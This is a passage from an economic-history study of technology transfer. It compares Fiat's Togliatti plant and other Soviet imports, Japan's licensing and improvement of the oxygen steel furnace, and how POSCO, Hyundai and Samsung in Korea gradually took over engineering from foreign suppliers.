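The car plant at Togliatti, on the Volga, was one of the more successful purchases. The Soviet government wanted to give workers more consumer goods and chose Fiat to design a plant that would make 600,000 cars a year. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* puts the cost at $550 million for Western equipment and at least another $1 billion of Soviet investment.

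*A Tale of Two Socialist Enterprises* (Fava 2021), which draws on Fiat and Russian archives, shows that choosing the car took almost five years. Engineers at the Soviet automotive research institute wanted an advanced front-wheel-drive model. But Fiat's president insisted on the 124, a conventional car that had just gone into production in Turin, and the Soviet minister and the plant's director also preferred a simple product. Fiat's chief designer had warned about bad roads, extreme cold and the lack of service stations. The two sides eventually modified more than 65 percent of the parts.

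They signed an agreement in May 1966 and a general contract on 15 August. Workers assembled the first six cars on 19 April 1970, according to www1.ru's *How Six Cars Changed the USSR* (2026). That was 44 months after the contract, compared with an average of more than five years for the chemical plants.

Sources disagree about when the plant reached its rated output. Jirásek and Becker (1990), in *East-West Technology Transfer*, say it achieved 600,000 cars a year in 1972. FIRSTonline's *When Fiat went to the Soviet Union*, by a former Fiat employee, says it became fully operational that November. If so, 600,000 is probably the annual rate it had reached by then rather than its total output for 1972. The CIA dates full operation to 1975. Start-up therefore took about two and a half years by the earlier date, or about five by the later one.

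Much more know-how passed between people in the Fiat project than in most Soviet purchases. About 2,500 Western technicians helped install equipment, train staff and start production, and 2,500 Soviet technicians trained in Italy, far more than the Stalingrad tractor plant had sent abroad. Fiat took part in every phase of the project and coordinated technology from many suppliers. According to Jirásek and Becker, it tested the production methods in Italy first. Fava found, however, that the plant used more automation than Fiat would have attempted in Turin. Fiat may have tested many of the methods separately without running them together on this scale.

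No Western truck maker agreed to play the same role at Kama River, so the Soviet side acted as its own general contractor. It chose capable suppliers but struggled to make their equipment work together. Kama still came to produce nearly half of the country's heavy trucks. The comparison suggests that an experienced coordinator can save time, though Kama's suppliers also had less access to the site.

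The project also hurt Fiat in ways that Teece's measure of transfer cost does not include. Its best engineers were busy with Togliatti when the company needed new models, and in FIRSTonline's assessment Fiat did not recover the lost ground until the early 1980s. FIRSTonline also reports that many employees were reluctant to return to the Soviet Union after their first home leave. A supplier that can spare enough experienced people for one such plant may not have enough for three at once.

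### Why the next plant was also foreign

By 1975 the Togliatti plant was making half of all Soviet passenger cars, so it had largely succeeded in absorbing Fiat's technology. But it renewed its contract with Fiat in 1970 and 1975, and in Fiat's view it had developed only two new models by 1990. One of them, the Samara of 1984, relied on help from Porsche and an Italian engineering firm. Fava concludes from the archives that the plant never became independent of foreign technology. The renewals alone would not prove that its engineers had learned nothing, since renewing a contract can be a cheap way to get new designs.

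Diffusion was rarer still in civilian industry because it required Soviet factories to reproduce the imported equipment. They seldom began the research needed to copy it until the original was running, two to seven years after a plant had first shown interest. East European officials estimated that copying a Western product then took another five to seven years. On these figures, a copy would appear 7 to 14 years after the first interest, by which time Western firms might have replaced the original.

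Copying a machine also required materials that its original manufacturer could readily get. In the late 1970s a Moscow institute took apart several American submersible oil pumps and spent years trying to reproduce them. Its engineers could see how the pumps worked, but officials would not release the nickel and other metals that made them durable, because defence had first claim on these metals. When a design did reach the prototype stage, responsibility for it passed from the State Committee for Science and Technology to the State Planning Committee, but neither was responsible for bringing it into general use.

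In chemicals, imports led to more imports, without the industry learning to build fertiliser plants itself. Western plants accounted for 72 percent of the ammonia capacity that the Soviet Union added between 1971 and 1975, and for 85 percent of what it planned to add in the next five years. The plants could still be worth buying, since Hanson estimated that imported fertiliser plants costing about 2 billion roubles made possible about 4 billion roubles of extra farm output between 1970 and 1975.

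The CIA argued that Soviet engineers were poorly prepared to extend imported technology because they had not designed it themselves. As with other purchased plants, most of the reasoning behind the design stayed with the supplier. *Soviet Energy Technologies*, an academic study, similarly warns that imports may not give the recipient the experience it needs to innovate further.

Fiat's record fits this argument. After designing the Togliatti plant, Fiat used the experience to build new factories in southern Italy and to sell production systems to Alfa Romeo, while the Soviet plant still needed outside designers.

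Soviet industry was also slow to spread technology that its own engineers had designed, so lack of design experience cannot be the whole explanation. Research institutes could collect bonuses before their ideas went into production, and factory managers had little reason to risk missing their output targets by adopting them. The Ryad computers, which the Soviet Union and its allies developed as working equivalents of an IBM series, were a partial exception. Their engineers had to do much of the design themselves and followed the first series with a second, although they based that one on IBM's models too.

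## Improving a licensed process: oxygen steelmaking in Japan

Soviet industry kept buying Western chemical plants because it could not reproduce or improve the ones it had. Japanese steelmakers did much better with the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian invention they licensed in 1956. Within six years one of them, Yawata, had corrected the furnace's two worst faults, and foreign companies were soon paying to use the corrections.

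### From six hours to 45 minutes

A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten pig iron, which contains about 4 percent carbon and is too brittle for most uses. Refining removes most of the carbon, along with impurities such as silicon and phosphorus. In the 1950s most steelmakers did this in an open-hearth furnace, where a flame passed over a shallow bath of pig iron and scrap. Heat and oxygen entered the metal slowly from above.

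The basic oxygen furnace refines a batch, or charge, as follows:

1. The crew loads scrap into a tall brick-lined vessel and pours in molten pig iron.
2. They lower a water-cooled pipe, called a lance, and blow nearly pure oxygen onto the metal at high speed.
3. The oxygen combines with carbon to form carbon monoxide (2C + O₂ → 2CO). The gas stirs the metal as it bubbles out, which brings more carbon into contact with oxygen.
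4. Silicon and phosphorus also combine with oxygen. Lime absorbs the products and forms slag, a liquid that floats on the steel.
5. These reactions give off enough heat to melt the scrap, so the furnace needs almost no fuel. The crew then tilts the vessel and pours out the steel.

Earlier converters blew air through the iron, but air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, which carries heat away without refining the metal. The change to oxygen was difficult and did not succeed on an industrial scale until the 1950s, according to Holappa (2019).

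Nakamura and Ohashi (2005) report in *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* that an oxygen furnace refined a charge in about 45 minutes, while an open hearth needed about six hours. Japanese production records from 1957 to 1967, analysed in Kobayashi's *The Effects of New Technology on Productivity* (2022), show a similar advantage. The average oxygen furnace held 73 tonnes and made 523,000 tonnes of steel a year, or about 20 full charges a day. The average open hearth held 89 tonnes but made only 93,000 tonnes a year, or about three charges a day. Per tonne of steel, the oxygen furnace used two-thirds as much electricity and about a hundredth as much heavy oil.

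Kobayashi also found that output per worker was five times as high. This figure is less reliable because the records did not separate the two groups of workers, so Kobayashi had to divide each steelworks' staff according to its number of furnaces.

### One licence for the whole industry

Robert Durrer made steel with pure oxygen in a Swiss laboratory in 1949, and the Austrian state steel company Voest then developed the process at its works in Linz. Voest made its first production batch there in 1952 (EBSCO, *Voest Develops the Basic Oxygen Process for Steelmaking*). In June 1956 its plant-building department won its first foreign order, for an oxygen steel plant at Rourkela in India (Gould and Duschlbauer, 2016, *The History of LD Steelmaking*).

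Two Japanese companies, Yawata and Nippon Kokan, had taken an early interest in the process. Japan had rebuilt its steel industry after the war with open hearths, which used a lot of scrap, and scrap was scarce at home and hard to import from the United States. Oxygen furnaces needed less. In Kobayashi's data, scrap made up about 19 percent of the metal loaded into them, compared with 38 percent for open hearths.

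Both companies wanted to be first and began competing for the rights. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which already screened technology contracts, stepped in to stop them from bidding up the price and either one from monopolising the process. It chose Nippon Kokan to sign the contract and had the other steelmakers take sublicences. It also offered tax relief on the new furnaces and exempted imported equipment from tariffs.

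The Japanese firms together paid a fixed fee of $1.4 million to license the oxygen furnace for 14 years. Nakamura and Ohashi quote the fee figures from Lynn's *How Japan Innovates* (1982), which compares the furnace's adoption in Japan and the United States. Each firm's royalty fell over time, so that all would have paid the same amount per tonne by the end. Japan made about 320 million tonnes of oxygen steel under the licence. Lynn put the cost at 0.36 cents a tonne, although the quoted totals work out at 0.44 cents. North American firms faced royalties of 15 to 25 cents a tonne or more, which would have come to at least $48 million on Japan's output.

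The fee looks low partly because Japanese output grew so much. At 15 cents a tonne, $1.4 million would have covered only about 9 million tonnes. If the process had disappointed, the Japanese firms could have paid more per tonne than the Americans. A fixed fee suits a buyer who correctly expects to expand quickly.

Yawata started Japan's first oxygen furnace in 1957, and Nippon Kokan followed in 1958. The first furnaces held about 50 tonnes. By 1968 oxygen furnaces were making 83 percent of the steel in Nakamura and Ohashi's data, up from 4 percent in 1957.

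### Experience that lost its value

Japanese engineers had gone to Austria to examine the process, but the crews at home still had to learn to run it. Many steelworks used the same workers for open-hearth and oxygen furnaces. Crews had hours to take samples and correct a charge in an open hearth, but only minutes in an oxygen furnace. Lynn found that experience with open hearths was a poor guide to how the new furnaces would behave.

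Nakamura and Ohashi estimated the effect of this experience by relating each plant's output to its labour, energy, furnace capacity and cumulative past production with each type of furnace. Doubling a plant's cumulative open-hearth production raised its output from the same inputs by about 37 percent, but most of that gain disappeared when the plant changed furnaces.

When thirteen open-hearth plants in the study added oxygen furnaces, their productivity fell by 13.9 percent, according to a method that compares each plant with its own past. A second method, which infers a plant's changing efficiency from the iron and scrap it used, gives a fall of 58.1 percent. Nakamura and Ohashi have more confidence in the smaller figure. On that estimate, the plants took about three years to regain their earlier productivity.

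Productivity here excludes the new furnace's built-in advantages, such as its much greater output from the same capacity. A plant could therefore make more steel than before while its crew was still running the furnace badly. Nakamura and Ohashi calculate that without the new furnaces, total output would have grown by 2.3 percent a year instead of 15.2 percent. But they assume that firms would have installed open hearths with the same capacity in tonnes per charge. An open hearth made only about a seventh as much steel from that capacity, so firms would probably have built more of them, and output would have grown faster.

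### Overflowing slag and waste gas

The licensed furnace had two serious faults. One was that slag foamed during refining. Some foam helped, but too much overflowed the vessel, wasting iron and filling the works with dust. The crew then had to stop production to clean the mouth of the vessel and the area below it. The problem grew as firms built bigger furnaces, because a stronger jet of oxygen from a single nozzle splashed metal out of the vessel and wore away its lining.

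Yawata's remedy, introduced in 1962, was a lance with several holes. Splitting the oxygen into three jets, for example, spreads it over a larger area and makes each jet strike the metal more gently, so the furnace can take in as much oxygen as before with less splashing. Steelworks could fit the new lance to existing furnaces, so the change was fairly cheap.

The other fault was the exhaust, a stream of hot carbon monoxide full of fine dust. At first steelmakers let air into the exhaust duct and burned the gas before cleaning it. Burning one cubic metre of carbon monoxide takes about 2.4 cubic metres of air, most of it nitrogen, and leaves about 2.9 cubic metres of gas at the same temperature and pressure. So the cleaning equipment had to handle almost three times as much gas, which became very expensive as furnaces grew and Japan tightened its pollution standards.

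Yawata's gas-recovery system, known as OG, kept the air out, which left a smaller volume of unburned gas that the works could clean and use as fuel. Air leaking in could cause an explosion, so engineers ran pilot-plant trials before settling on a design. Yawata installed the first full-size system on a 130-tonne furnace in 1962. It recovered about 60 percent of the energy in the waste gas, and later versions with a boiler recovered about 70 percent.

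These improvements came after five years of running the furnaces. Yawata made more than a fifth of Japan's oxygen steel, so it had a lot of operating experience and the most to gain from solving the problems. The ability to run a licensed process developed together with the ability to improve it, which happened much less often in Soviet plants where designers and operators worked for separate organisations.

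### Measuring what the improvements added

Nakamura and Ohashi (2011), in *Effects of Re-invention on Industry Growth and Productivity*, estimated the value of the two improvements from annual records of 19 plants belonging to eight firms between 1957 and 1968. The plants made about 95 percent of Japan's steel. The main equation was:

log(output) = plant effect + a × log(labour) + b × log(electricity) + c × log(capacity) + d × log(years of use) + g × lance share + h × gas-recovery share + time trend

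The lance share is the fraction of a plant's oxygen furnaces that had the new lance, and the gas-recovery share is the fraction that had the OG system. The two technologies spread at different speeds, which makes it possible to separate their effects. Every plant had the lance by 1965, but only half had gas recovery, because it required building a new installation beside the furnace.

Together the improvements accounted for about 30 percent of the growth in the furnaces' productivity. Nearly all of this came from gas recovery. The estimated gain from the lance was 1.1 percent and was not statistically significant, although it is consistent with engineering reports that the lance raised Yawata's steel yield by 0.8 to 1.7 percent.

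Nakamura and Ohashi then recalculated output from 1962 onwards as if no plant had adopted either improvement. They kept each plant's furnaces and workforce the same but let the plant choose the most profitable amount of electricity. In this calculation, output was about 14 percent lower on average, and the gap grew to about 20 percent by 1968.

Yawata had fitted the gas-recovery system to two of its seven furnaces in 1962, and the equation implies that this raised productivity by 12.6 percent. Fitting it to all seven would raise output by about 55 percent from the same inputs (12.6 percent divided by 2/7 gives 0.44, and e^0.44 ≈ 1.55). That is hard to believe, because the system mainly produced cleaner air and fuel, neither of which counts as steel output. Plants that installed it may have made other improvements at the same time, since Japanese firms were also introducing better lining bricks,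 probes that measured temperature and carbon during refining, and computer control.

The plant effects don't correct for managers who were getting better at everything. Nakamura and Ohashi tried to correct for this by predicting adoption from the plant's age and how far the firm's other plants had adopted the improvements. The corrected model fitted the data poorly, so they kept the simpler one. They also point out that they studied two inventions already known to have succeeded, so the results provide little evidence about the usual return on trying to improve a licensed process. The 30 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate of the combined effect of a group of changes made around the same time.

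### Where the rest of the growth came from

Kobayashi divided productivity growth between 1957 and 1967 into gains from running furnaces better, moving production between furnaces, and opening and closing them. The table combines the results for both types of furnace. The figure for opening and closing furnaces is recalculated from Kobayashi's estimates because the published shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

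| Source of growth | Share of total growth |
|---|---|
| Better operation of oxygen furnaces | 64 percent |
| Better operation of open hearths | 13 percent |
| Production moving from open hearths to oxygen furnaces | 29 percent |
| Furnaces opening and closing, mostly new oxygen furnaces | 26 percent |
| Production moving among existing oxygen furnaces | −40 percent |
| Production moving among existing open hearths | 8 percent |

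Better operation of the oxygen furnaces, including Yawata's two improvements, was therefore the largest source of growth. In 1957 the new furnaces were not clearly more productive than the old ones by Kobayashi's measure. Their advantage grew as crews gained experience and firms improved the equipment.

Kobayashi suggests that the negative figure reflects the cheap shared licence, which let less capable firms adopt the furnace. But much of the figure may come from the method. Whenever a new oxygen furnace opened, the existing ones made a smaller share of all oxygen steel, and the calculation counts this as a loss if they were better than the average furnace of either type. A simpler calculation that ignores openings and closings gives a loss of only about 3 percent. Kobayashi also had to divide each works' output among its furnaces according to their size, so the data contain little information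 about which furnace in a works was best.

Prices may also have affected the results. More than a third of the average gain at oxygen furnaces came in 1967, and open hearths gained just as much that year. Kobayashi measured output by its value minus the cost of materials and energy, so a change in the price of steel or scrap could explain a sudden rise at both types of furnace.

### Why American firms moved more slowly

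Some foreign steelmakers had oxygen furnaces before Japan did, but Japanese firms adopted them much faster. The licence fee seems too small to explain much of this gap, although later researchers cite Lynn's comparison with the United States, the main study of the difference, for the view that it does. At 25 cents a tonne, a works making a million tonnes a year would have paid $250,000, while its steel would have sold for more than $100 million. The sharing of the licence may have mattered more than the fee, because it gave every Japanese firm access to the process and a reason to discuss it with the others.

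Differences in demand are a stronger explanation. Japanese steel output was growing by about 15 percent a year, so firms needed new furnaces anyway. At first they added oxygen furnaces without closing many open hearths. Kobayashi's data include 121 open hearths in 1957, 128 in 1960 and 109 in 1965, while the number of oxygen furnaces rose from 2 to 10 to 41.

American demand grew much more slowly, so a new furnace would often have replaced one that still worked. Suppose an open hearth costs $70 a tonne to run and $12 to build, while an oxygen furnace costs $60 to run and $8 to build. A growing firm compares $82 with $68 and chooses the oxygen furnace. A firm that already owns an open hearth can't recover what it spent on it, so it compares $70 with $68. Switching would save it only $2 a tonne, so it may reasonably wait until the old furnace needs rebuilding.

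The age of the plants is only part of the explanation, because Japan also converted old steelworks. Of the 18 plants with oxygen furnaces in Nakamura and Ohashi's earlier study, 13 had previously used open hearths and five were new. Fuji Steel replaced open hearths at three existing works between 1965 and 1967, according to a company paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. By then oxygen furnaces made 98.6 percent of Fuji's steel.

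Raw materials also gave the two countries different incentives. American firms had plenty of scrap, and an open hearth could use more of it than an oxygen furnace could. Japan was short of scrap, which made the oxygen furnace more attractive, and its ore was low in phosphorus, which suited early versions of the furnace.

The early oxygen furnaces were small, which may have put off firms with very large works. But a 50-tonne furnace running 20 charges a day makes 1,000 tonnes, while a 200-tonne open hearth running three or four makes only 600 to 800. Small charges were therefore a poor reason to reject the process, although a large works would have needed several furnaces and enough oxygen to supply them.

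Nakamura and Ohashi attribute the slow foreign adoption mainly to the slag and exhaust problems. But Japanese firms had the same problems, and Kobayashi counts 24 oxygen furnaces in Japan by 1962, the year the remedies appeared. American managers may also have misjudged the process. Waiting was easier to justify before 1962 than afterwards, but without the costs of individual works it is hard to tell whether keeping an old furnace was a mistake or a sensible decision. Slow demand and plentiful scrap probably account for much of the delay, and managerial error probably made it worse in some firms.

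### Sharing the remedies

Yawata gave its Japanese competitors the technical details and operating results of both improvements free of charge, but charged foreign firms royalties. A West German firm adopted the gas-recovery system in 1963, and by the late 1970s U.S. Steel, Bethlehem, Armco and Inland were using Yawata's improvements under licence. The royalties from gas recovery eventually exceeded the modest $1.4 million Japan had paid for the original process.

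The steelmakers also exchanged information in other ways. In 1958 they set up a committee to compare results from their oxygen furnaces, and their engineers visited one another's works and discussed problems at conferences. A firm starting its first furnace in 1963 could therefore avoid several years of experiments. The competing British laser laboratories shared much less with each other.

Nakamura and Ohashi do not try to explain why Yawata was so generous to its Japanese rivals. In their simulation, Yawata still profited most from the improvements, earning about 30 percent more from them than Fuji, the next largest beneficiary. Because demand was growing rapidly, Yawata may also have lost fewer sales by helping a rival than it would have in a stagnant market.

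Sharing worked better for designs than for operating skill. In their earlier study, Nakamura and Ohashi found no sign that a plant benefited from the operating experience of other plants in the same firm, perhaps because so much depended on the age and use of each furnace. Their method included year effects, which would hide any knowledge that reached the whole industry at once. The contrast is still plausible, because a plant can install a lance from a drawing, but its crew has to learn how its own furnace behaves.

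### What the steelmakers already knew

By 1957 Yawata had been making iron and steel for more than half a century. German engineers guided the construction of its first blast furnace, which started in 1901, but they had gone home by the time the works shut it down a year and a half later. The Government of Japan (2018) attributes the shutdown to a shortage of money, construction problems and poor operating skill.

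An earlier government ironworks at Kamaishi had also failed. Its private successor did better by starting with small furnaces and expanding only after it had mastered the process, according to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment. By 1894 it was making 13,000 tonnes of pig iron a year, about 65 percent of Japan's output.

In the 1950s, by contrast, Yawata and Nippon Kokan already had some experience with air-blown converters, the older form of the technology. Yawata had used them until 1927, and Nippon Kokan had restarted one in 1949. Japanese blast furnaces were also becoming very efficient. Wada, who directed Yawata's research laboratory, reported that they used an average of 700 kilograms of coke per tonne of pig iron in 1957, and that one at Kukioka set a record of 525 kilograms in November 1958.

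The oxygen furnace replaced only one stage in these works. Experienced crews already supplied it with molten iron and rolled the steel it produced, and company laboratories could investigate its faults. Still, plants may have lost about three years of productivity by changing that one stage. A country building its first steelworks has to learn every stage at once, and a problem in one can stop the others. South Korea faced this when it began its first large integrated steelworks, and it turned to Japanese steelmakers for help.

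## Taking over engineering step by step: steel, ships, cars and memory chips in Korea

When the South Korean government set up the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO) in April 1968, none of the company's founding members had ever seen an integrated steelworks, according to *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* (Abe, 2025). Its first steelworks produced iron in June 1973 and reached its rated capacity within months. By 1981 POSCO had taken over most of the engineering that Japanese steelmakers had done for it.

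### Learning from a plan that failed

POSCO's first partner was a consortium of American and European companies, which in 1967 agreed to plan a steelworks that would make 600,000 tonnes a year. The Koreans had nobody who could judge the design, so in February 1968 their government hired Japanese steelmakers as advisers. That May, eight POSCO staff toured Japanese works and then flew to Pittsburgh to review the plan with the consortium. The Japanese advisers who joined them pointed out more than 100 problems, and the Koreans had to understand each one before raising it. For example, the design had no coke ovens, so Korea would have had to import all its coke. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that the steel would cost far more than the world price, lenders lost interest, and the plan collapsed.

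POSCO kept the people who had worked on the earlier plan, so the two years of failed negotiation also served as training. From November 1968, eight trainees spent several months at Fuji Steel's works, where they had desks beside the plant managers and attended the daily management meeting. Several trainees and members of the Pittsburgh team then helped write a new plan for 1.03 million tonnes a year. In December 1969 Japan agreed to finance it, partly with money it was already paying Korea under a 1965 settlement of claims from the colonial period.

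### The Japanese engineering contract

Yawata, Fuji and Nippon Kokan, known together as the Japan Group, signed a contract for the basic design in December 1969 and delivered the design the following March. Two further contracts, in July 1970 and May 1971, covered detailed planning, advice during construction, operator training and help with start-up.

The Japan Group made the works easier to run by reducing the size of the steelmaking furnaces and replacing continuous casting with the older method of pouring steel into moulds. It did this partly because money was short and partly because the engineers doubted that beginners could master the newest equipment. Even in Japan, only 5.6 percent of steel was continuously cast in 1970. For important equipment, the design report also gave the assumptions and calculations behind each specification, which POSCO's engineers later used to design expansions.

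*Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden, 1989) describes POSCO's first steelworks as almost entirely a turnkey project, in which POSCO supplied only the physical labour. Abe gives POSCO a larger role, saying that Japanese suppliers designed and guaranteed each plant but POSCO hired and supervised the Korean builders and controlled the schedule. Abe's is probably the better account of who managed the work, because it draws on POSCO's construction records and interviews with Japanese staff who had worked on the site. Both Amsden and Abe say that the engineering was Japanese.

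### From broken piles to full output

POSCO began with the hot strip mill, which rolls thick slabs of steel into thin sheet, because it could earn money from imported slabs before the blast furnace was ready. Construction started in October 1970, but concrete piles soon broke or stuck in a layer of gravel, apparently because builders had used them before the concrete had hardened. A Japanese engineer showed the crews how to clear the gravel with a jet of high-pressure water. The Japan Group and the supplier thought a three-month delay was unavoidable, but POSCO's president, Park Tae-joon, had his managers take daily turns running the site, with a target of 800 cubic metres of concrete a day. They recovered much of the lost time, and the mill opened in October 1972.

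Before the Pohang works started up, POSCO sent 597 people to Japan and Austria for operator training, and 152 of them learned rolling. At the end of their course at the Muroran works, the trainees ran the mill by themselves while Park watched. In Pohang, workers rehearsed their jobs in an open field, shouting orders to one another.

The whole project took 39 months, according to POSCO (2023), and the first iron flowed on 9 June 1973. The Korea Times (2011) reports that the works reached full production in four months, eight months sooner than expected. Amsden's figures support this. The works made 44.5 percent of a full year's rated output in the second half of 1973, so it averaged 89 percent of its rated capacity over those six months. In 1974 it ran at 114 percent. By comparison, Stalingrad's tractor plant took 22 months to reach its designed rate, and the Fiat plant at Togliatti took at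 least two and a half years.

POSCO beat the rating by 14 percent in the first full year, which suggests that the Japan Group had set it cautiously, so part of POSCO's speed reflects an easy target. Simpler equipment also helped, and the hot strip mill's crew had eight months of practice before the blast furnace started.

Full output did not mean high quality. The manager of POSCO's quality department complained that the contract with the Japan Group had "not one word" about quality. In a 1986 survey, steel users rated Korean wire rod as highly as Japanese wire rod, but they were less satisfied with the finish of Korean sheet for car bodies.

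### Four expansions, with less help each time

POSCO enlarged the Pohang works three times by 1981. The table shows how much foreign engineering each phase needed. The payment figures come from Amsden, and the completion dates from POSCO's company history and Kang (2002), in *The POSCO Industries*.

| Phase | Completed | Capacity added (million tonnes a year) | Payments for foreign engineering | Payment per tonne of capacity |
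|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 1973 | 1.03 | $6.31 million | $6.13 |
| 2 | May 1976 | 1.57 | $5.98 million | $3.81 |
| 3 | December 1978 | 2.9 | $7.01 million | $2.42 |
| 4 | 1981 | 3.6 | $0.38 million | $0.11 |

Foreign engineers also spent less time on the project, about 119,000 person-days in the first phase and 64,200 in the second. Amsden gives these figures in hours, but Abe gives nearly the same figures in person-days, which must be the right unit. The first-phase figure would mean an average of about 120 foreigners at work each day if it is in days, but only about 15 if it is in hours, and the hot strip mill's suppliers alone had about 150 people there at the peak.

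In the second phase, POSCO wrote more detailed requirements for the new equipment, and a design company it had formed with a Japanese consultancy took on about four times as much work as before. POSCO also introduced continuous casting. Construction took 30 months, although the expansion was 1.5 times the size of the original works.

In the third phase, POSCO tried to do everything except the basic design on its own, but the expansion was nearly twice the size of the previous one, and POSCO had to ask the Japan Group for help again partway through. This probably explains why payments rose. By the fourth phase, POSCO's engineers were writing the master plan and the Japan Group only reviewed it.

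Abe credits POSCO's progress partly to keeping the same engineers on the same equipment. Kim Jong-jin, for instance, trained in Japan in 1968, worked on the plan for the hot strip mill, led the installation of its machinery, took a group of operators to Muroran and became the mill's manager. He had worked on the mill for three years by the time it opened.

### Ships: a yard built around its first order

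The Hyundai group, which had grown out of a construction company, sent more than 70 engineers to Scotland from 1972 to learn yard layout from A&P Appledore, the firm that designed its shipyard. A Greek shipowner, George Livanos, ordered two 260,000-tonne tankers on condition that they exactly copy one built by another Scottish firm, Scott Lithgow. Hyundai bought Scott Lithgow's drawings and ordered the same equipment from the same suppliers. It also hired five experienced European shipbuilders and made one of them, a Dane, president of the yard. Work on the steel began in April 1973, when only one of the yard's seven docks was ready.

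Scott Lithgow had room for only half a tanker at a time, so it built its ships in two parts, and Hyundai had to do the same. The two halves of Hyundai's ship didn't fit together. The launch slipped from October 1973 to February 1974, and problems installing the machinery delayed delivery until October, even though some people worked from six in the morning until three the next morning.

Hyundai also got help from Kawasaki, a Japanese shipbuilder with more orders than it could handle. Kawasaki subcontracted two tankers to Hyundai in 1974, trained 200 of Hyundai's people in Japan and sent foremen to the Korean yard. But Hyundai was still delivering ships late after it had finished the Kawasaki order and the Europeans had gone home. The tanker market had collapsed by then, and buyers used the delays to justify refusing five ships. Hyundai set up its own shipping line to take them.

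Amsden attributes the contrast with POSCO to the nature of the work. Much of a steelworks' technology is built into its equipment, but shipbuilding depends more on people, who must coordinate thousands of separate tasks. At first Hyundai's foremen followed the habits of the smaller yards they came from, and nervous workers left extra metal on every plate they cut. These problems were hard to solve with drawings.

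Hyundai created a design office of 300 people to correct the mistakes. It kept buying basic designs from consultants until it found that they accepted no responsibility if a ship failed to perform as designed. By 1983 the office had 900 people, and Hyundai was buying outside designs only for special ships. Even in 1986, Hyundai spent $300,000 to make a basic design it could have bought for $200,000. But the labour needed to build a 60,000-tonne bulk carrier fell from a million hours in 1979 to 550,000 in 1986.

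### Cars: one supplier for each missing skill

Hyundai Motor began assembling Ford's Cortina in 1968, mostly from imported parts. When the government pressed carmakers in the early 1970s to produce a Korean model, Hyundai bought each skill it lacked from a different source. The management scholar Linsu Kim describes these purchases in *Imitation to Innovation* (1997), a book on technological learning in Korean firms.

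Italdesign of Turin styled the car, the Pony. Hyundai licensed the engine, gearbox and rear axle from Mitsubishi of Japan. To organise production, it hired George Turnbull, a former British Leyland executive, and six other British engineers. Five Hyundai engineers spent about a year and a half at Italdesign. They shared a flat and met every evening to review what they had learned that day. Hyundai showed the Pony at the Turin motor show in October 1974 and began production at the end of 1975.

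Because Hyundai split the work this way, no supplier controlled the whole car, whereas Ford might have controlled it through a joint venture. Hyundai also had to make the parts work together itself, which is difficult for a beginner. The Soviet side had struggled with this at the Kama River truck plant, but Hyundai had seven years of assembly experience and had hired people who had launched cars before.

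Replacing the licensed engine took much longer. In the mid-1980s Hyundai began developing its own with help from the British engineering firm Ricardo. The first prototype took 14 months to build and broke apart in its first test. The team scrapped 11 more before one survived, and made 288 design changes. The engine, called the Alpha, went on sale in 1991, about 15 years after the first Pony.

### Memory chips: a licensed design and two teams

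Samsung had made simple chips since it bought into a small Korean semiconductor company in 1974. In early 1983 it announced that it would make advanced memory chips, starting with the 64K, which stores about 64,000 bits. It licensed the circuit design from Micron, a small American company, and sent engineers there for training.

Samsung also recruited Korean engineers who had earned doctorates in the United States and worked for American chip companies. Some joined a new laboratory in California, while others led the team in Korea. The licensed design specified the circuit, but the Korean team still had to develop a production process that yielded working chips. It did so by November 1983, about six months after starting. Samsung built the factory at the same time, also in about six months, and began selling the chip in 1984.

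For the next generation, the 256K chip, Samsung had its two teams work in parallel. The Korean team again started from a Micron design, while the team in California developed its own. This cost more, but the licensed version gave Samsung a fallback if its own design failed, and engineers moving between the two sites could pass on what each team had learned.

Samsung moved quickly on the 64K chip but still lost money on it. The chip's price fell from about $4 to 30 cents by 1985, less than it cost Samsung to make. Samsung could carry on because the rest of the group could cover the losses.

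### Kim's sequence and Amsden's engineers

In a 1980 paper on Korean electronics, Kim proposed that firms in a late-industrialising country go through three stages. They first acquire a mature foreign technology as a package and use it with few changes. They then assimilate it, as local engineers learn how it works and begin to produce related products without the supplier. Finally, they improve it through their own research. Firms in the countries where a technology originates usually follow roughly the reverse order, starting with research and later settling on a standard process. Kim later added that a firm needs intense effort as well as existing knowledge, and that Korean managers often deliberately created crises by setting deadlines that seemed impossible.

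Hyundai Motor fits Kim's sequence well: it assembled Fords, then produced the Pony with a licensed engine, and then developed its own engine, the Alpha. POSCO fits less well because it worked on several stages at once. Its staff were reviewing a basic design in 1968, five years before they made any iron, and it opened a research centre in 1977. Amsden describes POSCO as learning in many areas at once. Kim's stages are therefore a better guide to when a firm can manage without help than to when it should start learning each task.

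Amsden put more weight on who did the learning. POSCO assigned its best people to production and paired each plant manager with a Japanese consultant. Shift foremen were experienced engineers with degrees. New graduates worked on all three shifts, and each production department had its own group of 15 to 20 engineers to solve technical problems. POSCO also delayed computerized process control because it believed computers would keep its staff from gaining experience.

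### What foreign contracts did for ordinary firms

These four companies were exceptional, so we can learn little from them about what a typical Korean firm gained from foreign technology. Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, collected records of all 1,634 technology contracts that Korean firms signed between 1970 and 1982. Japanese firms were the sellers in 57 percent of the contracts and American firms in 21 percent. Nearly all the contracts were for blueprints or training, and the seller had to ensure that the Korean buyer could make a specified product to a specified standard by a set date.

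Firms that sign such contracts may already be growing faster than others. Choi and Shim therefore looked for buyers whose foreign partner had cancelled after the government approved the deal, for reasons such as the partner's bankruptcy. They matched each of these firms with up to three similar ones in the same region and industry whose contracts went ahead. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Seven years later, the firms that got their technology had 61 percent higher sales and 101 percent higher revenue-based total factor productivity than those whose partners had cancelled. The gains built up over about four years before levelling off.

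The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the comparison uses only 38 matches and the two results are hard to reconcile. If productivity doubled while sales rose by 61 percent, the firms must have used about a fifth fewer inputs, which would be strange for growing businesses.

Nearby firms without foreign technology gained too. When the share of local firms in an industry that had it rose by one percentage point, sales at those without it rose by 2.7 percent. In a district with 50 firms in the industry, one more contract would raise the others' sales by about 5 percent. Firms also became more likely to sign contracts of their own. To rule out local booms as the cause, Choi and Shim used only the changes in the share that they could predict from large business groups' decisions about their plants elsewhere. In Italy, firms near those that had sent managers to America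 hardly benefited. One possible reason for the difference is that Korean workers changed jobs more often and took what they knew with them. In seven medium-sized Korean shipyards in 1979, 55 percent of employees had been there for less than a year.

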